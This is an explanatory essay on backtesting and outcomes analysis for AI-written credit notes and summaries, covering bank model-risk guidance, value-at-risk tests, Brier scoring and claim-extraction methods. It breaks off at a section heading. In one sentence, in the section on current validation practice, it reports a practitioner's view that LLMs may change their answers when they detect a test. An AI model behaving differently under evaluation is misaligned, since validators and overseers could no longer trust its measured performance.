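# Outcomes Analysis and Backtesting for Free-Text AI Judgments and Summaries

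## Checking a model against outcomes, and what changes when the output is text

Outcomes analysis checks a model by comparing its outputs with what later happened. For example, a bank that uses a model to predict loan defaults later compares the prediction with the number of defaults that occurred. Weather services and professional forecasters do much the same. The practice developed around models that output numbers.

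Large language models (LLMs) are AI models trained on large amounts of text to generate text in response to a written prompt. A bank can ask one for a risk narrative, a summary of a credit file or a loan recommendation, and get a few paragraphs of prose. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written at Wells Fargo, lists among the uses in banks a chatbot that retrieves and summarises outside research for credit memos, the documents that support a lending decision. It is unclear whether a bank can check such prose against later events, as it checks a default forecast, or what it would have to do to the prose first.

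### What the US bank guidance asks for

The standard definitions come from American bank supervisors. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow from decisions based on wrong or misused models. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The details are in the attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

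The attachment divides model validation into three elements. Validators review whether the design is sound, monitor the model in use, and carry out outcomes analysis, "a comparison of model outputs to corresponding actual outcomes". A backtest is one form of outcomes analysis. It compares forecasts with actual results over a period that the developers did not use to build the model, and at a frequency that matches the forecast horizon, so validators check a one-day forecast daily and a one-year forecast yearly. The period must be separate because a model can fit the data used to build it very well and still predict badly. The Federal Reserve and OCC add that good performance on data held back during development is no substitute for a backtest. They describe the purpose as "to test the model, not individual forecast values", a distinction that also matters when the output is text.

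In April 2026 the two agencies, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced the earlier guidance with a shorter document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Outcomes analysis is almost unchanged and still means comparing a model's outputs with "corresponding real-world outcomes" in light of the model's objectives and business use. Backtesting is mentioned only as an example and is not defined, so the 2011 guidance still explains more fully how to do it. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it.

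One remark in SR 26-2 seems to offer a way to evaluate written judgments. The Federal Reserve notes that some models depend heavily on what experts think, and that comparing the numbers from such a model with actual results helps to show how good the experts' views were. The 2011 attachment has the remark in nearly the same words. Suppose loan officers grade a borrower's management from one to five, and a formula turns the grades and some financial ratios into a probability of default. The bank cannot test a grade directly, but it can compare the probabilities with actual defaults. If including the grades does not make the probabilities more accurate, that is evidence about the quality of the officers' judgment.

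Both versions of the guidance define a model by its quantitative estimates, though, so a judgment must be expressed as a number before it can be tested this way. The 2011 letter allows wholly qualitative inputs "provided that the output is quantitative in nature". It leaves more qualitative approaches outside its scope but still calls for banks to control them rigorously. Under that definition, a paragraph of prose was already outside the guidance before generative AI was excluded.

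### A backtest worked through

The 2011 attachment gives value-at-risk as its well-known example of a backtest. A bank's one-day 99% value-at-risk is a loss threshold that the trading portfolio will exceed on one day in a hundred if the model is right. Suppose the model sets the threshold at $10 million one morning. That evening, the risk staff check the day's profit or loss, and they would count a loss of $13 million as an exception but not a loss of $6 million. The threshold may change each day, but its meaning stays the same, so the staff can keep a running count of exceptions. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

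The number of exceptions will vary by chance around the expected 2.5, so the bank needs to know how far from 2.5 the count must be to be evidence against the model. If the model is right and the days are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution with a 1% chance of an exception each day. The chance of no exceptions is then 8%, and the chance of four or fewer is 89%.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body that sets bank capital standards, based its 1996 traffic-light scheme on these probabilities. Up to four exceptions in 250 days put a model in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, which a correct model would reach about 11% of the time. Ten or more put it in the red zone, which a correct model would reach about once in 4,000 years of testing. Exceptions could also raise a bank's required capital. The 1996 rules calculated that capital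 by multiplying the value-at-risk figure by at least three, but a bank with seven exceptions had to use at least 3.65.

The economist Paul Kupiec proposed a more formal test in 1995. It compares how probable the observed count is under two exception rates, the promised one and the one that fits the data best. With $n$ days, $x$ exceptions and a promised rate $p$, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

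$$LR = 2\left[(n-x)\ln\frac{1-x/n}{1-p} + x\ln\frac{x/n}{p}\right].$$

With seven exceptions in 250 days, the observed rate is 7/250, or 2.8%, compared with the predicted 1%. The first term is 243 × ln(0.972/0.99), about −4.46, and the second is 7 × ln(2.8), about 7.21. Their sum is 2.75, which doubles to 5.50. If the model were correct, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so at the usual 5% level the bank rejects the model. With six exceptions, the statistic is 3.56 and the bank does not reject the model. A year with no exceptions gives 5.03, which is grounds for rejecting the model as too cautious.

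Six exceptions put a model in the yellow zone but are not enough for Kupiec's test to reject it, because the Basel Committee and Kupiec chose different thresholds, and someone has to choose one. A pass is weak evidence by itself. If the true exception rate were 2%, twice what the bank believes, the model would still finish in the green zone about 44% of the time, and Kupiec's test would reject it in only about one year in four. The count also doesn't reflect timing, since seven exceptions within two weeks give the same Kupiec statistic, 5.50, as seven scattered over the year. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore told banks to look for clusters of exceptions and to check the loss distribution at other percentiles.

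Even this imperfect test depends on conditions that a risk manager rarely has to think about, because they already hold on a trading desk. The model's output is a number, and each output has one matching outcome, the day's profit or loss, which the accounts department would have computed anyway. The horizon is fixed at a day. A tolerance agreed beforehand separates bad luck from a bad model. The test repeats 250 times a year.

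### The Northfield note

Now suppose that a bank's AI system reads the file on a borrower, a fictional company called Northfield, and writes:

> Refinancing pressure at Northfield is building. A covenant breach is likely within a year. The bank should cut its credit line.

(A covenant is a promise in a loan agreement, for instance to keep debt below four times annual earnings. Breaking it usually gives the lender the right to demand repayment or renegotiate.) A credit officer would find nothing odd in the note. Set against the conditions of the value-at-risk test, it looks like this:

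| | Value-at-risk forecast | "Refinancing pressure … is building" | "A covenant breach is likely within a year" | "The bank should cut its credit line" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical output | $10 million, at 99% | None | None; "likely" holds the place of a probability | None |
| Matching outcome | The day's profit or loss | None agreed | Breach or no breach, once someone settles the edge cases | None that anyone can observe directly |
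| Fixed horizon | One day | None | One year, presumably from the date of the note | None |
| Tolerance | One to six exceptions in 250 days (Kupiec) | None | None | None |
| Repetitions | 250 a year | One | One | One |

The sentence about a breach comes closest, because it gives an event, a deadline and a word that expresses some degree of confidence. Even so, readers could disagree a year later about whether the claim came true if Northfield misses the covenant in March and its lenders waive the breach in April, or about whether a covenant on somebody else's loan counts. A resolution rule would settle such questions by fixing the source, date and threshold in advance, but the AI system did not write one. If no breach occurs, the bank learns little, because likely events often fail to happen.

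The sentence about refinancing pressure is harder to check, although it sounds more factual. "Pressure" might mean a higher yield on Northfield's bonds, a large repayment falling due or a bank declining to renew a facility. These can move in different directions in the same month. Whoever picks one as the outcome is partly deciding what the sentence meant.

The recommendation makes no explicit prediction, and acting on it can change the outcome used to judge it. If the bank cuts the line, Northfield has less cash and a breach becomes more likely, so the advice may look wise partly because the bank followed it. If the bank leaves the line alone, nobody finds out what a cut would have done. A trading desk's profit or loss doesn't present a comparable problem, at least when the bank's trades are small relative to the market.

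The shortage of repetitions affects all of them. Pooling notes about many borrowers is one way around it, and fits the 2011 principle that the test is of the model, not of any single forecast. But credit notes contain different kinds of claims, so pooling 250 of them is not equivalent to collecting 250 daily value-at-risk figures, which are all the same kind of forecast. The number of claims needed to reach a verdict on text has to be calculated separately.

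### Scoring probabilities: Brier score, calibration and base rate

Suppose the bank decides that "likely" means 70%. The claim about the breach is then a probability forecast of a yes-or-no event, which forecasters have had tools to evaluate since the meteorologist Glenn Brier published his score in 1950.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. The note scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if Northfield breaches and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. The score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected result by stating the probability they believe. Analysts average it over many forecasts because a single score of 0.49 is weak evidence of poor forecasting.

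Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the system puts the chance of a breach at 70% in each of twenty notes and fourteen of the borrowers breach, it is well calibrated at that level. If only nine breach, the observed rate is 45%, and a credit officer who knows this can lower the next 70% forecast accordingly. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so the term does not apply to the Northfield note alone.

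A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless, which is why the base rate matters. The base rate is how often events of a given kind happen, and it is the forecast someone would make with no special information. Suppose 8% of the bank's borrowers breach a covenant in a given year. A clerk who reads no files and writes "8%" for each of a hundred borrowers will be perfectly calibrated if eight breach, with an average Brier score of 0.08 × 0.92² + 0.92 × 0.08², or about 0.074. That is much better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. An AI system that scored 0.09 on the same borrowers would also beat 0.25, but it would still have done worse than the clerk.

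To beat the clerk, a system has to distinguish riskier borrowers from safer ones. For example, it might give ten borrowers a 50% chance of breach, and five of them breach. It gives the other 90 a 1-in-30 chance, and three of them breach. The system is exactly as well calibrated as the clerk, but making this distinction improves its Brier score to 0.054. Any claim that an AI system's written judgments are accurate needs this comparison with the clerk, because raw scores look better the rarer the event is.

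### Where the regulators stand

US bank supervisors have not asked anyone to check generative AI against outcomes. In a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies call generative and agentic models (agentic systems take actions as well as produce output) "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them from the guidance. In the same footnote, they still direct banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to decide what controls such tools need. The principles of SR 26-2 continue to apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

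The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that carried the guidance to national banks, also promised that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future." The request would cover model risk management, and in particular banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On July 9, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December.

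On November 4, 2026, the OCC also issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which contains a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new official term for artificial intelligence, adopted following an executive order, and does not imply a system more capable than people. The OCC explains that the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers the rest. The framework is not binding, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

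The OCC framework has sixteen components, ranging from privacy to cybersecurity. Two of them, model risk management and performance monitoring, come close to outcomes analysis, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises both. Under model risk management, certain established principles "may be instructive", with adjustments for systems that give different answers to the same question or that a vendor keeps updating. Under performance monitoring, a bank may set its metrics and thresholds according to the possible consequences, and may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. In the law firm's summary, neither component includes comparing written judgments with later events, but a bank could still choose that comparison as a metric.

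The framework also affects how much scrutiny something like the Northfield note would attract. Examiners may rank a use more by its possible consequences and how much authority the bank has handed over than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. A system that writes credit notes is officially a drafting aid, but how far that lowers the risk depends on what the credit officer does with the note. An officer who nearly always follows the recommendation has given the system more authority than its official role implies.

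### What validators measure now

Banks have acted before the supervisors. Bhattacharyya and colleagues set out a full validation framework for generative AI along the lines of SR 11-7. Under "outcomes analysis" they include performance metrics, replication of outputs, robustness, overfitting, patterns of error under stress, and detection of hallucinations (false statements that the model makes up) and toxic language. These are sensible things to test, but the list does not include comparing outputs with later events, although a performance metric can do this when an LLM's output is a label, such as fraud or no fraud. The framework is mainly about generated text, and for that "outcomes analysis" has come to mean checking the quality of the output rather than comparing it with what happened in the world.

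Much current work concerns stability, meaning whether the system gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) run one prompt many times, group the replies by meaning, and treat the groups' shares as a probability distribution. They then change the prompt and measure how far the distribution moves. One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares.

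In a hypothetical test on Northfield, the system runs 100 times and calls a breach likely in 80 runs, possible in 15 and unlikely in 5. After a harmless rewording, the counts are 60, 30 and 10. The distance is half of 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05, which is 0.20, on a scale from zero for identical distributions to one for distributions with nothing in common. A bank should want to know that rewording moves a fifth of the answers. But a system that called the breach likely in all 100 runs under every phrasing would score zero whether or not Northfield ever breached. Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that a measure of this kind describes a change in behaviour and cannot determine whether the change is desirable. Their method can use a correct answer as the benchmark, if someone can supply one.

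Agreement with human reviewers is the other common measure. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, an article in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, lists "human-alignment", stability and variation across prompts as quantitative proxies for reliable reasoning. In *Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking*, a joint project of Virgin Money and the accounting firm PwC, Gonis, Kalantzaki and colleagues combined expert judgment with automated grading by other LLMs. They assessed the accuracy, coverage, bias, relevance and several other qualities of more than a thousand outputs from tools that draft content, summarise documents and answer questions about them. Experts can catch a misread balance sheet, but they can only forecast whether Northfield will breach. Agreement on that question is therefore only a proxy, because it shows that the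 system's forecast matches the experts' and not that either is right. If the experts are too pessimistic about retailers, a system that shares their pessimism will score well.

A summary is faithful if it says only what its source supports, and hallucination checks on summaries test for much the same thing. Both compare the summary with a document that already exists. If an analyst writes in a memo on file that a breach is likely, a summary that repeats this is faithful even if the analyst turns out to be wrong. A summary that includes an invented upcoming bond repayment is unfaithful, but it may by luck be right about the breach. Faithfulness may be most of what a bank needs from a tool that only condenses documents, but the Northfield note does more than condense.

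A validator can compute all these measures on the day the system writes the note. That is a large part of their appeal, but it also means that none of them compares the note with an outcome. The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC already covered two of them. The agencies put sensitivity analysis, which tests whether small changes in the input cause large changes in the output, under the soundness of the design. They put benchmarking, which compares a model's output with somebody else's estimate, under monitoring, and warned that a good match can give a bank "a false degree of comfort". They did not intend either to replace the third element, outcomes analysis.

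Some practitioners think the third element is outdated. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, argues that backtesting "offers limited insight" into LLMs because they keep learning and adapting after validation, may respond unexpectedly to a change in context, and can alter their answers when they detect a test. Breeden, who runs a company that sells analytics to lenders, would instead put the effort into continuous monitoring, with a second LLM checking samples of the first one's messages against a list of human-written assertions and the bank's own records. This seems right for a call-centre assistant that quotes interest rates, because the bank's database holds the correct rate at the time of the quote. But a prediction that a borrower will breach a covenant next spring can't be checked against the bank's records when the model makes it.

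The claim about learning is too broad, since many deployed LLMs stay fixed between updates and a bank can often record which version it used. But model changes still create a practical difficulty that a trading desk does not have. The desk can gather evidence on a value-at-risk model throughout the year, and the model can stay the same for that whole time. When an LLM makes a forecast with a one-year horizon, the bank has to wait a year for the first evidence of its accuracy, and by then the vendor may well have replaced the LLM.

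## Extracting checkable claims from a text

To compare a written note with later events, a bank first has to split the note into claims, single statements that are each true or false. Most methods come from fact-checking, where researchers break an LLM's answer into short claims and check each one against Wikipedia or a web search. These methods work fairly well on settled facts, but they tend to discard the forecasts that a backtest needs.

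### The steps

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a typical procedure, which they call Claimify. Suppose it receives this passage from the file on Northfield:

> Northfield makes packaging in Ohio and Kentucky. It renewed its $40 million credit line in March, reflecting its close ties with lenders.

Ordinary software splits the passage into sentences. An LLM then selects the sentences with checkable content and removes any uncheckable parts from them. Here it would remove "reflecting its close ties with lenders", which is the writer's interpretation. Claimify runs the selection three times and keeps a sentence only if the LLM finds checkable content in at least two runs.

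The next step is to add missing context. "It" clearly refers to Northfield, but "March" needs a year. Claimify treats a meaning as clear if a group of readers would probably agree on it. If the surrounding text doesn't establish the year, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including the parts that were clear.

The LLM then splits what remains into single claims: Northfield makes packaging in Ohio, it makes packaging in Kentucky, and it renewed a $40 million credit line in March 2026. Claimify generally puts inferred wording in square brackets so that readers can see which words the author did not write.

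The last step is to remove duplicate claims. Duplicates are harder to catch when their wording differs, as in "Northfield renewed its facility" and "lenders extended Northfield's credit line", which describe the same event.

### How the main methods differ

This line of work began with FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to check LLM-written biographies. It breaks a biography into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, from Jerry Wei and colleagues in 2024, reuses FActScore's instructions and adds steps to replace vague references and drop irrelevant claims.

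FActScore and SAFE both treat everything in a text as checkable. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that FActScore left pronouns unresolved and that SAFE produced trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split one remark about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place.

VeriScore extracts only statements about an event or a state, along with the details of time and place that identify it. Three raters compared the claims it extracted from 120 texts with those SAFE extracted, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. These preferences don't show how much of the text either method missed.

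Metropolitansky and Larson measured the omissions by running four methods with the same LLM, GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which contained about 6,500 sentences. One method, DnD, splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt.

| | SAFE | DnD | VeriScore | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 24,185 | 29,036 | 7,475 | 12,533 |
| Sentences that yield a claim | 98.7% | 96.5% | 40.4% | 58.3% |
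| Claims that follow from the source | 96.6% | 89.1% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Checkable details captured | 87.4% | 92.2% | 56.1% | 87.6% |
| Uncheckable details left out | 26.2% | 19.5% | 96.9% | 88.8% |

One method extracted 7,475 claims and another extracted 29,036 from the same text, so "90% of the claims were correct" means little without the name of the extractor. VeriScore almost never distorts or pads a text, but it misses nearly half of the checkable details. Claimify has the best balance of fidelity and coverage, but its designers ran the comparison and excluded sentences that Claimify had discarded as ambiguous from the last two rows.

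They also tested whether missing context matters. An LLM rewrote each claim to include all the available context, and they searched for evidence on both the original and the fuller version. With Google as the search engine, the verdict changed for about 12% of Claimify's claims. In another 8%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the original did not support the fuller version. The other methods did slightly worse.

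LLMs now rarely distort a text outright when they extract claims from it. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 LLM-extracted claims by hand. One claim misstated its source, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

No single method had replaced these by 2026. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, run with GPT-5. Newer methods mostly address how finely to split the text. *ElementCheck* (2026) reports that LLMs split sentences too finely and change the meaning, and it adjusts the size of the pieces to the complexity of the claim.

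*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores a core fact with separate qualifiers for time, place or condition. If a text says that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, and only the year is wrong, the claim loses one point of three instead of failing entirely. On LLM-written biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, against 0.090 for VeriScore, on a scale from zero to one. That gain is small, and splitting did not help on short claims. Checking each short claim whole gave F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 86.2 and 87.6 with two LLMs, against 85.9 and 83.5 after TriQua had split it. A sentence as short as "A covenant breach is likely within a year" is probably best checked whole.

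### Why these methods lose forecasts

Metropolitansky and Larson told their human annotators that advice and speculation about the future are not checkable facts, and Claimify follows much the same rule. One of their test sentences listed threats to certain organisms and added that they "may not survive much longer without conservation efforts". Claimify kept the threats and deleted the prediction. The rule would remove everything in the Northfield note if applied strictly, because the sentence about pressure is too general, the statement about the breach is speculation, and the statement about the credit line is advice.

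Claim extraction can keep forecasts that are attributed to someone. In Claimify, the LLM is instructed to keep a sentence about what some economists anticipate, and it would presumably also keep "the analyst expects a breach". But the fact-checker would then check whether the analyst expects a breach, not whether one occurs, which tests faithfulness.

Later steps also assume that the facts are settled, so switching off the rule is not enough. VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported". On the day someone makes a forecast, the evidence is always inconclusive, so careful and foolish forecasts both count as unsupported.

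Splitting a text into atomic claims causes subtler errors. Suppose a note gives a 60% chance, if interest rates stay high, that Northfield will breach its covenant and its lenders will waive the breach. An extractor that splits this sentence produces "Northfield will breach its covenant", an unconditional forecast that isn't in the note. The 60% also applies to the breach and the waiver together, not to each alone.

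TriQua could keep the condition as a qualifier, but its partial credit is wrong for forecasts. If a note predicts a breach within a year and the breach comes in month fourteen, TriQua gives half credit because the core fact is right and only the deadline is wrong. But the forecast was false, and a bank that acted on it would have acted on the wrong year.

### Finding the forecasts

Other researchers detect forward-looking statements directly. *Numerical Claim Detection in Finance* (2024) classifies sentences in analyst reports and earnings calls by whether they make a financial claim about the future or report a past figure. *Automatic detection of relevant information, predictions and forecasts in financial news* (2024) compares the passages its system highlights with those that five people marked. On a measure of text overlap where 1 is a perfect match, the system scored 0.98 and a rule-based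 method scored 0.71. But the system marks useful background as well as forecasts, so its score doesn't show that it can tell them apart.

Results were much worse on a much harder test. In *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026), three people marked the forward-looking claims in 50 IPO filings, and ten LLMs were then asked to find the 5,066 claims that at least two people had marked. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest precision, at 17.5%, so roughly five of every six passages it extracted matched none of these claims. It found 66% of the claims, while Gemma 4 31B found 83% with slightly lower precision.

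These figures are probably too pessimistic for a credit note, because the average filing ran to 208,000 tokens (word fragments) and the average claim to 37, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Some of the mismatch comes from disagreement over what counts as a claim and where it ends. People disagree about this too. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators had the simpler task of spotting factual claims, and their agreement score after two practice rounds was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

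Kannan and colleagues also sorted a sample of 1,000 claims by how directly later evidence could settle them. A claim that a product will launch in a named country by a given quarter is directly verifiable. An aim to expand abroad is indirectly verifiable because it lacks a precise benchmark, and a wish to "revolutionize sustainable living" is only aspirational. Annotators with access to later filings marked 29.7% of the sample as indeterminate. The researchers chose filings containing letters from founders or chief executives, which are full of aspiration, so the indeterminate share may be lower in other documents.

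### The record a forecast needs

Once someone has found a forecast, it needs more structure than a fact does. A usable record has six fields, namely the event, the threshold that separates yes from no, the deadline, any condition, the author's stated likelihood and a resolution rule. If the AI system wrote the Northfield note on 30 June 2026, the record for the covenant breach might look like this:

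| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Northfield fails a financial covenant in its loan from the bank | The note, narrowed to the bank's own loan |
| Threshold | Debt above 4.0 times annual earnings on a quarterly test date | The loan agreement |
| Deadline | Test dates from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027 | "Within a year", counted from the date of the note |
| Condition | None | |
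| Stated likelihood | "Likely" | The note |
| Resolution rule | On 31 August 2027, read the four compliance certificates in the loan file. One failed test makes the claim true, even if the lenders waive it. If no certificate shows a failure but one is missing, the claim stays unresolved. | The validator |

The extracted claim keeps the author's word for likelihood, because turning "likely" into a number is a separate step with its own errors. The date for reading the file is two months after the deadline, to give borrowers time to prepare the last certificate.

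Even this rule can count a good warning as wrong, because lenders sometimes loosen a covenant before the borrower fails it. If Northfield's lenders raise the limit from 4.0 to 5.0 in November and its debt reaches 4.6 times earnings in December, there is no breach. The validator could instead apply the 4.0 limit throughout, which would test the credit judgment better but depart from the literal meaning of "breach". Either choice is defensible if the validator makes it in 2026, but in 2027 it would be too easy to pick the one that makes the system look better.

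The fullest public instructions for writing such rules are in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting company FutureSearch. They tell LLM agents to define every term that could cause a dispute, even "meeting". The source must be certain to exist when the question is settled, so a regular publication is acceptable but a one-off report that a consultancy might write is not. Each question needs a start date and an end date, with a time zone, and a person should be able to settle it in about ten minutes.

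When a concept is hard to define, the instructions suggest using a measurable part of it as a proxy. For example, the agent can ask whether either of two countries will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, instead of whether they will go to war.

### When a threshold decides the verdict

"Refinancing pressure at Northfield is building" can be checked only after someone replaces it with a claim that specifies a measure, a threshold and a period. One possible measure is the spread on Northfield's bonds, which is the extra yield investors demand over government bonds. Suppose the spread was 4.2 percentage points on 31 March, 4.0 on 30 June, when the system wrote the note, and 4.6 on 30 September. Suppose also that Northfield's debt due within twelve months rose from $80 million to $120 million over the summer.

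| Possible rule | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The spread rises by at least 0.5 points by 30 September | Up 0.6 | True |
| The spread rises by at least 1 point by 30 September | Up 0.6 | False |
| The spread was higher on 30 June than on 31 March | Down 0.2 | False |
| Debt due within twelve months is higher on 30 September than on 30 June | Up $40 million | True |

A credit officer could defend any of these rules. The one that looks back to March may be closest to the wording, since "is building" describes the present. For the same note and facts, the validator's choice of rule determines whether the system counts as right.

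The recommendation to cut the credit line does not yield a record at any threshold.

A bank could ask the AI system to produce the record along with the prose, so that the system supplies its own threshold. This seems better than having a validator choose the threshold, but someone still has to check that the record and the prose agree, because a credit officer who reads only the prose may act on a stronger warning than the one in the record.

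### Automatic question writing

LLMs can now write well-formed forecasting questions in bulk. Bosse and colleagues started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles but also 500 written explanations of revenue forecasts. Their agents drafted 14,073 loose questions, then gave each one precise terms, dates and sources. After filtering strictly for quality, ambiguity and resolvability and removing duplicates, they had 1,499 questions.

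A human forecaster later worked through 100 of these questions and found three that nobody could fairly resolve. The researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions are sound, and that the forecasting site Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its own. Experts who rated the wording of 149 questions accepted 112, called 25 trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or flawed. That rejection rate is higher than the 3% that failed in practice, perhaps because the ambiguity in many questions never affects how they resolve.

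However, these agents write questions for a tournament, and some of their methods don't suit a backtest. They are instructed to put quality ahead of faithfulness to the original question, and to move numerical thresholds towards the point of greatest uncertainty. If a note warned that Northfield's debt might pass six times earnings, such an agent could turn this into a question about 4.3 times earnings. That might be a better test of forecasters, but the note's author never made a forecast about 4.3. The filters also removed 89% of the refined questions. This does no harm in a tournament, but a bank would be scoring its AI system on an unrepresentative subset of its claims.

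*Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing work to the Northfield problem. American public companies must describe their risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but they rarely attach probabilities. An LLM turned the risk sections of 2,820 filings into 6,109 yes-or-no questions without human editing. Each question named a company and set a deadline. An LLM also read the companies' later filings and judged that about a third of the events had happened.

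The conversion shows that vague risk language can be turned into dated questions at scale, but it does not establish that the questions match what the companies meant. The LLM could also use risks that were only implied in a filing. One question was whether the chip designer Ceva would announce a new or larger share buyback, which few readers would call a risk. This hardly matters for training a forecasting model, which was the purpose of the conversion. But a bank judging the author of a risk section would need to know which questions came from risks the author raised.

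Validators also have to extract the records from the note before anyone looks at the outcome. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a system that writes up to three questions per news article, each with a source, a date and an answer format. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that yes-or-no questions written from news are biased towards events that happened. A validator who learns that Northfield sold a factory before checking whether the note predicted the sale will introduce the same bias.

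### Open extraction or a fixed list

The methods so far all use open extraction, which takes whatever claims a text contains. The alternative is to write a list of questions once and look for the answers in every text. For credit notes, the questions might include whether the borrower will breach a covenant within twelve months, whether its internal rating will fall, and whether it will miss a payment. Researchers have scored analysts' reports with one such list of ten questions.

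With a fixed list, the validator writes each resolution rule only once and can take care over it. Notes on 250 borrowers give up to 250 forecasts of the same kind of event, which is much closer to the daily value-at-risk test than a mix of different claims would be. The bank also knows from its own records how often borrowers breach covenants, so it can compare the system's forecasts with a baseline that always predicts that rate, such as 8%.

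The drawback is that the list may miss the point of a note. If the most valuable sentence in a file is a warning that Northfield's largest customer is about to leave, a list about covenants and ratings will not capture it. Many notes will also leave some questions unanswered. The Northfield note answers the question about covenants but not the other two. An LLM that must fill in an answer may infer one from the gloomy tone, so "not addressed" has to be a permitted answer. The scoring rule should specify whether to penalise unanswered questions.

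*From Articles to Premises* (2026) uses a compromise for fact-checking, in which the LLM extracts statements freely but must keep the number of statements between a set minimum and maximum, with no repeats. The maximum would stop one long note from dominating the results. A minimum seems unwise for credit notes, because an LLM that must find three forecasts in a note containing only one will probably invent the other two.

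For a bank, the fixed list looks like the better basis for a verdict. Open extraction is still worth running on a sample of notes to find what the list omits.

### Measuring what extraction loses and adds

Extraction can go wrong even when every claim it returns looks sensible, and the easiest failure to overlook is dropping vague sentences without recording them. Suppose one AI system makes a dated forecast in each of 100 notes, while another makes one only in the 20 easiest cases and writes "pressure is building" in the other 80. The vaguer system will probably look more accurate if only extracted claims are scored.

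The remedy is to report the yield at two levels. One is the share of texts that give at least one checkable claim, which is 100% for the first system and 20% for the second. The other is the share of judgments within a text that become claims, which is one in three for the Northfield note because only the sentence about the breach becomes one. The extractor should also log why it drops each sentence, as Claimify does when it labels sentences that have no checkable content or that it can't disambiguate.

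The yield of checkable claims depends on the kind of text as well as its quality. Song and colleagues found 0.03 claims per sentence in LLM-written stories and 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books. A bank should therefore compare yields only between notes of the same type.

Trivial claims distort the results in the other direction. If a note wrongly predicts a breach and correctly predicts that Northfield will publish its accounts, keep its name and do seven other routine things, nine of its ten claims are true. One measure is the trivial share, the proportion of claims about events whose base rate is below 5% or above 95%. The cut-off is arbitrary. The validator should report these claims separately instead of deleting them, because a default may have a base rate of 2% and still be the event the bank cares about most.

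To measure repetition, the validator can divide the number of claims by the number of distinct events. If a note mentions the same breach in its opening, analysis and conclusion, the ratio for that breach is three, but the breach should count once.

The third failure is adding precision that the author never gave. A simple measure of this is the supplied share, the proportion of filled fields whose content comes from outside the text. The supplied share is two in five in the covenant breach record, because the threshold comes from the loan agreement and the resolution rule comes from the validator. It would be higher for "refinancing pressure".

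A high supplied share does no harm if different validators would supply the same thing. To test this, a second validator can fill in the records without seeing the first set, and the bank can count how often the two sets lead to different verdicts. In the refinancing pressure example, four of the six possible pairs of the four rules give different verdicts. If the verdicts on a large share of a system's claims depend this much on the choice of rule, its accuracy figure mostly reflects the choices of the people who wrote the rules.

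## Turning words such as "likely" into probabilities

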